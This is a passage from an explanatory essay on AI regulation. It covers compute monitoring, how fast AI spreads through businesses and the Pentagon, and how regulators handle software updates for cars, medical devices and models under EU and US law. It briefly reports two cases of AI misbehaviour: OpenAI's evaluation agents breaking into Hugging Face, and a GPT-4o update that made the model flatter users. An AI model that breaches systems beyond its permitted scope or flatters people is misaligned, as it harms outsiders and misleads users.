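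The harder problem is that hardware already installed can run any later software. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic took over all the computing capacity at xAI's first Memphis site in May 2026, so a competitor began using a data centre built to train Grok. Satellite images could not have revealed the change. A ban on new data centres would have left every existing chip available for training and running new models.

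A fixed limit on hardware would also restrict AI less as algorithms improved. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to measure the improvement, and estimates already differ widely.

Counting chips is most useful for deciding where to look, since it can identify the few companies able to train the largest models. An inspector would then need the operator's records to find out who was using the chips and for what. The public knows the price and length of Anthropic's contract because SpaceX disclosed them to prospective shareholders, and a regulator could require similar disclosure for any very large rental of computing power.

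## Business adoption and the argument that AI spreads slowly

Data centres limit how fast developers can build better models and how many people can use them at once. Once a model is available, people and organisations still need time to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who questioned the test of GPT-4 on prime numbers, build on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades.

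### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research result to its effect on society into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Costly hardware and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Unreliable performance outside the laboratory |
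| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Learning when the product helps and when it fails |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and customs adjust | Reorganising work and changing rules |

Instant delivery removes the wait between innovation and adoption, but leaves the other delays in place. Innovation also depends on adoption, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use their products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to show that each version was safe enough before they could collect data in harder conditions.

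Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used a transformer.

One of their examples is a tool from Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicts sepsis very well in old records, but a warning is useless if it depends on the doctor having already noticed the disease.

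The sepsis tool's failures are a good reason for caution, but they are weaker evidence that hospitals adopt AI slowly, because hospitals were already using the tool when those failures became clear.

The electrification of factories is better evidence for the claim about speed. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to it gained little at first. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

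AI might need less of this rebuilding. *Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic analysis of the essay, suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to adapt the job to the machine. It also suggests that a few bold companies could adopt AI quickly and drive cautious ones out of business, and compares them to Uber, which ignored taxi laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor use Uber as evidence that reckless adoption can hurt a company. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise, another aggressive developer, lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. But they concede that social media companies got away with much more, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Reckless adoption is therefore most likely to benefit a company when the harm is hard to trace.

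### Access is faster than use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. When the Bureau asked a broader question, the share was about 18 per cent in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. The jump from 10 to 18 per cent comes mainly from the new question, so only changes within each series are a good guide to growth. Adoption grew by about a quarter of a percentage point a month on the old question and half a point a month on the new one. At half a point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031.

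ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 500 million in April 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "deployment is not diffusion". They want to know how much time people spend using AI and what they use it for.

A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The researchers estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Each gain is a quarter of the matching share of hours, so the estimate assumes that AI makes an hour of work 25 per cent more productive. Even a large benefit per hour adds little to total productivity when people use AI for so few hours.

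*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, objects that surveys of adults miss businesses' use of AI through APIs, and probably miss the heaviest individual users. The criticism is fair, and the survey also predates reasoning models. The reply adds that smartphones and social media, which took years rather than decades to spread, are a better comparison than the personal computer.

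Use of reasoning models also lagged behind access. Almost a year after OpenAI released o1-preview, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used a reasoning model on any given day. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 began switching to one automatically when a question seemed to need it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the low figure as evidence of slow adoption. But the later rise shows that a provider can sometimes overcome users' habits by changing a default, though it can't reorganise a hospital that way.

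Counting users can also exaggerate how much risky work AI does. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but its count included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

### Why more use has had little effect on profits

Even heavy use may not make a company more profitable. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent.

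That 37 per cent is not comparable with the Census figures, because the two surveys cover different companies. It also does not prove that AI has no value, since companies already earning more from AI may have increased their gains, and others may have passed their savings on to customers. But if new models were quickly transforming businesses, we would expect more companies to notice some effect.

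Software development is a revealing case because AI is unusually good at it. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not increase to match. MIT Sloan describes the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A simple calculation shows how so much extra coding could produce so few extra releases. Suppose a team takes one month to produce a release and spends a share c of that time writing code. If AI makes coding s times as fast and changes nothing else, the new time is:

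T = (1 − c) + c/s

If we treat 180 per cent more activity as coding 2.8 times as fast, s is 2.8. For a team that spends 36 per cent of its time coding, T is 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77 months. The team can produce 1/0.77 = 1.3 times as many releases, which matches the 30 per cent increase. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56 per cent more releases (1/0.64 = 1.56).

The 36 per cent figure is an illustration, because the 180 per cent is the top of a range and more activity does not always mean faster work. But the same limit applies whenever AI speeds up one part of a job. To gain more, the team would have to spend less time on its other work, such as deciding what to build and testing the result. People also have limited time to try new software, however much is produced.

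Access, use and economic effect move at different speeds because different people control them. A provider can give everyone access in a day. Users then decide whether the product is worth learning, and managers decide whether to reorganise work around it. A company's customers and competitors also affect whether it makes money from the change.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The US military is a useful test of how much of this delay an organisation can avoid if its leaders want speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy ordering officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release. The department also made this a main criterion for buying models, set up a board that could waive requirements not imposed by law, and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough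 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Progress has been slower than the target suggests. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025 but did not add ChatGPT or Grok until 31 August 2026. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a ChatGPT version for sensitive unclassified information began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July.

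Adding a new supplier probably takes longer than updating a model from an existing one, so the launch dates don't show how quickly the department will receive later models. But even with an order from the top, the department took more than six months to bring in a chatbot that civilians had used since 2022.

GenAI.mil's growth also slowed after a fast start. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced more than one million unique users after two months. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* put the total at more than 1.7 million by the end of August, out of over 3 million personnel. That is about 500,000 new users a month for the first two months and about 100,000 a month afterwards. These totals may include people who logged in only once.

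Some gains have required in-person help. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a team that worked in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an agent that cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. The team then recruited the officers involved to help spread the agent's use. The figures come from the team's leader, but his account fits the history of electrification, whose benefits depended on people redesigning the work.

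Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in a military campaign called Operation Epic Fury. This is a counterexample to the idea that organisations keep new AI away from high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because much of it is classified, so their theory may still be right about civilian life.

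Removing a model that an organisation depends on can also take time. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, after another court had struck down a related government action, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

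The department also ordered its staff to stop using Claude in national security systems. Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reports that the department expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude about seven months after the designation. Removing Fable 5 had been much quicker, partly because few customers depended on it yet.

### Harms that need only a few users

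In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They say their argument for gradual economic change depends on AI spreading slowly, while their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

An AI developer can also use a model before releasing it. The company needs no procurement contract, and its programmers already know how to use the technology. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. Anthropic is not a typical business, but a developer's internal use matters more than an ordinary company's if it speeds up work on the next model.

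Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that risks arise when companies deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. This distinction still holds if a test that can affect other people's computers counts as deployment, but a regulator who waits for a public release would start too late.

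They also expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. That check is weaker at an AI developer, where the same company builds the model, tests it and decides how much freedom to give it.

### Resilience, and how quickly it can spread

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend addressing these risks through resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster, and paying people who reported them, while governments did not restrict access to computers.

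Defenders have benefited from powerful automated tools before. Fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders often have better access to the system they are testing. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

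They consider restrictions on AI a poor substitute, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare, as Anthropic intended when it gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first. But to keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and API access, and keep tightening the rules as others caught up.

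Slow adoption also delays defences, which leaves more targets exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as especially vulnerable, and by their own theory these are the kinds of organisation that are likely to change slowly. An attacker could start using a new model within days, while a hospital might need months to approve and install a fix.

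Central defences can avoid part of this problem. A browser company can repair a flaw for millions of people through an automatic update, much as OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o. This helps less with old hospital equipment or software that nobody maintains. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done too little, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund it. A president can restrict one company much more easily, as the Fable 5 order showed.

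### What evidence would separate the views

Whether AI spreads slowly is better judged by how often it makes important decisions without a person checking them, and by how soon after a model's release organisations allow this. Growth in chatbot sign-ups would be weak evidence for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential work, even where no regulation prevented it. If hospitals or banks began handing such decisions to new models within months of release, that would be strong evidence against their view.

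Economic data could also test their view. If downloads and profits stay flat while models keep improving, the obstacles are probably in organisations and markets. If software releases start to rise as fast as coding activity, or companies built around AI start taking customers from cautious rivals, those obstacles are weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively.

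To assess resilience to misuse, researchers could compare how long attackers take to exploit a new capability with how long hospitals, schools and utilities take to protect themselves. Resilience is working if most of these organisations are protected before attackers can exploit the capability. An average would hide the slowest organisations, which attackers are likely to target.

The effects of internal use are harder to study because developers hold most of the evidence. Outsiders would need to know which unreleased models a company uses, what those models can access, and how often they exceed their instructions. Developers could publish this information, or governments could require them to report it before a model goes on sale.

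## Cars and medical devices: approving a process for updates

Carmakers and medical device companies also change their products' software after regulators have approved them. If regulators examined every new version, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, they would soon have too few examiners to keep up. In both industries, they instead approve the way a company makes and tests its updates, and the company may then release certain updates without seeking approval again.

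### The carmaker's update system

In countries that use type approval, an authority tests a sample vehicle, and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle built to the same design. A later software update can alter the braking or steering that the authority tested. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this problem for cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates, before an authority will approve a new type of vehicle. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, officials audit the system and conduct interviews, which is very different from how they enforce conventional vehicle rules. They also test a vehicle to confirm that the company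 does what its documents describe. The EU has applied the regulation to all new types of mass-produced car since July 2024.

The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must assess the company again before renewing it. Officials can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the rules. But a vehicle's existing approval stays valid after the certificate expires, so the main penalty for letting it lapse is that the company can't get new vehicle types approved.

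Suppose a carmaker discovers a fault in the steering software of cars already on the road. To fix it over the air, the company would go through these steps:

1. It identifies the affected cars and any other systems that depend on the steering software.
2. It assesses whether the fix affects a type-approved system. For example, the fix might add a function, or change the steering so much that the original test results no longer apply.
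3. If the fix affects the approval, the company notifies the authority, which either accepts that the car still complies or asks for new tests. Otherwise the company relies on its own testing.
4. It tells owners what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take.
5. The car installs the update only when it is safe to do so and the battery has enough power. If installation fails, the car must restore the old version or enter a safe state.
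6. The company tells owners whether the update worked, and keeps a record of its purpose, its effects and the tests it passed.

Step 2 is the weak point, because the company decides whether its own update is important enough to show to the authority. A company in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor. Officials can ask for its records, but by then the update may already be installed in thousands of cars.

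### A version number that inspectors can read

The regulation also provides for a software identification number, called an RXSWIN, for each approved system. In an example from UL Solutions, a testing company, the number for a steering system starts with a code for UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering, followed by the manufacturer's own number for the software version. The manufacturer must issue a new number whenever a change leads to a new or extended approval.

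An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each number, with hashes or similar data to check that nobody has altered the files. None of the AI providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offers a comparable check.

Officials are still working out the details more than five years after the regulation came into force. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists proposals from spring 2026 to add software identification to over a dozen other UN regulations. It also describes a dispute about who should do the auditing. Germany reported a case in which one country's authority had certified a company's update system and another country's had approved its vehicle, which made it harder to assess problems and enforce the rules. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. Britain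 objected that the certificate covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would cause serious difficulties for companies that use several authorities.

### The medical device maker's change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves something narrower, a list of future changes to one device, which it calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their likely effects. The company submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the company can release the listed changes without a new application for each. A version that diagnosed a different disease would normally fall outside the plan and need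 a new application.

The FDA has also tried an approach closer to the carmakers' certificate. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes a pilot programme launched under a 2017 plan that offered faster reviews to software developers who could show "organizational excellence". The agency proposed change control plans in 2019.

Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans, has already been through the process. It looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 similar diseases. The FDA authorised the first version, which used only the scan, in 2024. The second version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and goes back to the first version's method if any of these is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer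 System*, compared the two on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Measure | Minimum in the plan | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease it detects) | Above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity (share of other patients it correctly clears) | Above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

The plan also required the company to show statistically that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. For sensitivity, the estimated change was a gain of 3.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. The update passed because even a loss of 1.2 points is well within the 10-point margin.

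The company had to show that a version's true sensitivity was above 30 per cent. With only 83 patients, chance could affect the result, so a version had to score well above 30 per cent to pass. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need to detect about 33 of the 83, or 40 per cent. The first version achieved 41 per cent, so the second could have missed only one more patient than the first and still passed.

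Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include staff of IMVARIA, the maker of Fibresolve, accept that the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. The test is better evidence that the update did no harm than that it helped. Using the same patients makes the comparison fair, but a company that tested version after version on them could end up with a program that works better on those 300 people than on anyone else. A regulator could prevent this by requiring some new patients in each test.

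*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had a change plan, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA did not finalise its guidance until that December, so the figure is weak evidence of how popular the plans will become.

### Can a general-purpose model have a change plan?

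Doctors use Fibresolve to answer one question, and they can eventually find out whether the answer was right. A general-purpose model has no single use, no agreed measure of accuracy and no list of approved characteristics. In early 2025, OpenAI could have written a plan promising better maths scores and no decline on its safety tests. The GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter users would probably have met both conditions.

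Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updates to language models stay within limits declared in advance. They first stated which questions an update was supposed to affect. After training, they counted how many answers to all other questions had changed, a measure they call leakage. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from a pool of 34,136 in eleven subject areas, nearly all multiple-choice.

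In one test they trained a version of Qwen on medical questions. The update changed 22.1 per cent of its answers to medical questions and 9.9 per cent of its answers to everything else. Since only 18.4 per cent of the questions were medical, the share of changes that fell within the declared limits was:

(0.184 × 0.221) / (0.184 × 0.221 + 0.816 × 0.099) = 0.335

Two-thirds of the changed answers were in subjects that the update was not supposed to affect. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this, because accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7 per cent of the answers there switched between right and wrong.

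Another update was meant to teach the model to file science and technology news under business. In the training questions, business was always option C and science always option D. The model partly learned to prefer the letter C, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 10.5 points. A developer whose change plan honestly described the update as a change to how the model files news would have been wrong about its effects.

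To reduce leakage on multiple-choice questions, Usama and Qadir penalised the model during training for departing from the old version's answers on a sample of ordinary questions. This cut leakage by a factor of three to seven for the medical, legal and news updates, after they also shuffled the answer options in the news training. The models kept most of the intended changes, though one lost part of a small improvement in medicine.

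An auditor can check the result easily, because it takes no expert to see whether two versions gave different answers. If an update changed 2 per cent of answers outside its limits, the chance of finding no change in n random questions from outside those limits would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 149. Usama and Qadir's methods need 172 questions if the auditor chooses the 2 per cent threshold in advance and 451 otherwise. Both let the auditor check the results continuously and stop as soon as there is enough evidence.

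Small changes can still add up. If each update is allowed to change 5 per cent of answers beyond its limits, five updates (the number OpenAI made to GPT-4o) could change up to 25 per cent. Twenty could change all of them, which would make the guarantee worthless. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each version with the one it first approved, as IMVARIA did, as well as with the previous one.

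The method failed on open-ended conversation. When Usama and Qadir ran an unchanged model with its requests grouped differently, the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of its replies changed. No updated model could pass a test against so much random variation. Their study is a preprint and did not include any of the leading hosted models, but it suggests that a company could make a precise promise in a change plan about a model that sorts insurance claims into categories, but not about the same model used as a chatbot.

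### Auditing the process instead

A regulator can check how a company makes its updates even if nobody can list everything the model does. *Update Opacity* (2026) argues that companies could voluntarily adopt this kind of control for any AI system, with requirements set in advance, monitoring after release and renewed checks after a substantial change.

Much of the carmakers' system would work for a hosted model. An auditor could confirm that the company gives every version its own identifier, records the purpose of each change, tests it before release and can restore the old version. These checks would make silent updates much harder to hide. They would also require fewer examiners than approving each version, since a company that updated its model every month would release 36 versions during one three-year certificate.

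An audit of this kind would probably not have stopped the April 2025 update, because an auditor might not have thought to test for flattery either. But an auditor with the power to withdraw a certificate could have checked afterwards that OpenAI added the test it promised. Without one, the public had to rely on the company's word.

AI also changes a lot in three years, so a process designed for chatbots that came before o1 might not include the right tests for a reasoning model. Carmakers must tell the authority about any change that affects their certificate, and the authority then decides whether to carry out new checks. An AI regulator could treat a new training method as such a change.

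Regulators could combine a process audit with a few fixed limits. They could not list every acceptable use of a general-purpose model, but they could require each update to stay below a set score on tests that measure, for example, how much the model helps with biological weapons. A company would need specific permission to release an update that exceeded the limit. Regulators would have to specify the harness as well as the score. These rules would not control the changes other people make to open-weight models after release.

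Another option is to restrict which parts of the system can change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that help make lending decisions. The lender allows changes only to the harness, and each change must come from a fixed set of edits and be accepted under a fixed rule. The lender can then document the possible versions before using the system. This makes the changes much easier to approve, but the lender gives up any improvement from better weights.

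Customers can also run their own checks. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patient records has a stated use, even though the model does not. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that such customers write down how the model is allowed to behave, test the riskiest kinds of failure and block any update that falls short. But a customer can refuse an update only while the provider keeps the old version available, and the customers in Facchini's audits had about three months at best. A hospital that needed longer would need a contract requiring the provider to keep the old version running.

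## European and American AI laws: when an updated model counts as a new one

Like regulators of cars and medical devices, lawmakers writing AI rules have to decide which updates need a new check. Some European and American rules require a company to repeat its checks after a large enough change, while others require a check once a year whether or not anything has changed.

### High-risk systems in the EU

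The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and another for the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on. The provider of a high-risk system is usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight.

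The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count if the provider specified them in advance. Much like a company with an FDA change plan, the maker of a hiring tool could declare at the start that the tool will keep learning from new applications and describe how its performance may change.

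For most high-risk uses, including hiring, Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own systems. The same company therefore decides whether a change is substantial and whether the changed system passes the assessment. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet include the amendments.

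The Omnibus also postponed these rules. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will apply to uses such as hiring and education from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their designs later change significantly. A company with an old hiring tool therefore has a reason not to redesign it significantly, even if doing so would make it fairer.

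Companies that build on someone else's model are in a harder position because they don't control it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a firm can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, by using a general-purpose tool to sift CVs. If the developer updates the model, the firm must work out whether its own system still complies, and it may not know about the update. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to determine, which makes it hard to tell whether the purpose has changed. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

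### A provider's own updates

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

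The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model from its large pre-training run onward, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update by the provider therefore doesn't create a new model. The provider must still keep the documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

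This approach prevents a company from escaping its duties by calling a new version minor. But two versions of one model can differ greatly. Under the Commission's definition, R1-Zero would be a later stage of DeepSeek-V3-Base, although reasoning training made it far better at mathematics.

Providers of models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the definition, this grace period also covers later updates to those models, so OpenAI could update GPT-4o in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline.

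### When another company changes the model

A different test applies when a company modifies another provider's model. The Commission wants the company to take on a provider's duties only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

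For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the model has 100 billion parameters and a company fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens, the computation is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰

That is about 1/5,500 of the threshold. To reach it, the company would need to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is more like a second pre-training run than a fine-tune. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and expects the number to grow.

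If another company had trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the modification would have fallen below the threshold despite R1's large gain in reasoning ability. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 1.1 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's reasoning training used 512 chips for roughly 278 hours. At a generous 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that is 5.1 × 10²³ operations, less than half the threshold. The amount of computing used to modify a model is therefore a poor guide to how much its abilities have changed.

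The threshold can fall sharply if the original developer keeps its figures secret. If a company can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. R1's reasoning training would have used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran at 30 per cent of full speed, which is several times the lower fallback of 3.3 × 10²². The same work could therefore make a company a provider or leave it with no new duties, depending on what the original developer had published.

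Distillation is easy to miss under these rules because developers don't have to count the computing that trained the stronger model. They do count the computing used to generate private training examples, but this is usually far less. Such thresholds are also provisional. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft suggested a threshold of 10²² operations for a general-purpose model, and the final version raised it to 10²³.

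### Updating the safety report

A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers more specific instructions about updates. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI has, send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Examples in the Code include a material change in the model's capabilities caused by further post-training, new tools or more computing at the time of use. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model. Signatories must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

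These rules suit hosted models better than the one-third threshold does, because they cover changes to the surrounding software as well as to the weights. But the company still has to judge which changes are material. Abraham and Bucknall criticise current frameworks for relying on words such as "material" and "substantial" without specifying how large a change in behaviour counts.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks or recall models, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that don't follow the Code can expect more requests for information, including about changes to their models. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical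 discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when cooperation fails.

### California, New York City and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require a report. Outsiders can therefore read each company's test and compare it with those of its competitors.

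Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools every year, rather than after each model update. The employer has to arrange the audit, even if its tool runs on a hosted model that someone else can change the next day.

Facchini, whose repeated audits showed how quickly results can go out of date, proposes requiring a new audit when a model changes. Providers would have to announce changes, and every API response would identify the version that produced it. Audits would then follow model updates, but an employer using a frequently updated model might need several a year. Facchini also suggests auditing whole classes of models, which could reduce repeated work where related models share a bias.

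Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is easy to schedule and hard for a company to avoid by calling an update minor. However, auditors who test only the current version can miss anything the company released and withdrew during the year. They are more likely to find such a change if they also read the company's records of updates and complaints.

### What the GPT-4o update would have triggered

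GPT-4o's sycophantic update came in April 2025, before most of these rules applied. If all of them had been in force, the results would probably have been:

| Rule | What requires a new check | Result for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Nothing for ordinary conversation |
| EU general-purpose rules | No single event, because duties are continuous | Updated documentation and continued risk assessment |
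| EU Code of Practice | Reason to think the risk explanation no longer holds | Probably no new report |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably nothing |
| New York City's audit law | A year since the last audit | Nothing |
| Illinois's audit law | The annual audit | Nothing until the next audit |

The entries for the EU's general-purpose rules assume that GPT-4o's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The total was probably below California's limit of 10²⁶. Even if it had been above that limit, OpenAI could have said that a change of personality was not substantial.

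The Code of Practice is the hardest of these rules to apply to the update. Its safety chapter focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Flattering millions of people resembles manipulation in some ways, but OpenAI had not intended to manipulate anyone, and its safety tests had found nothing alarming. The company could have concluded in good faith that its explanation of the model's risks still held.

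OpenAI first released the update only in ChatGPT, so a hiring tool built on GPT-4o through the API would not have received it immediately. If the update had reached the tool and made it rate weak applicants too generously, the tool's maker might have needed a new assessment under the high-risk rules.

OpenAI might have had to report harm to users even if the update required no new check. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI would have had to consider whether the model contributed to any of the mental health crises that The New York Times reported, though the April update probably explains few of them. By late November 2026, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about other safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

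### Three triggers for a new check

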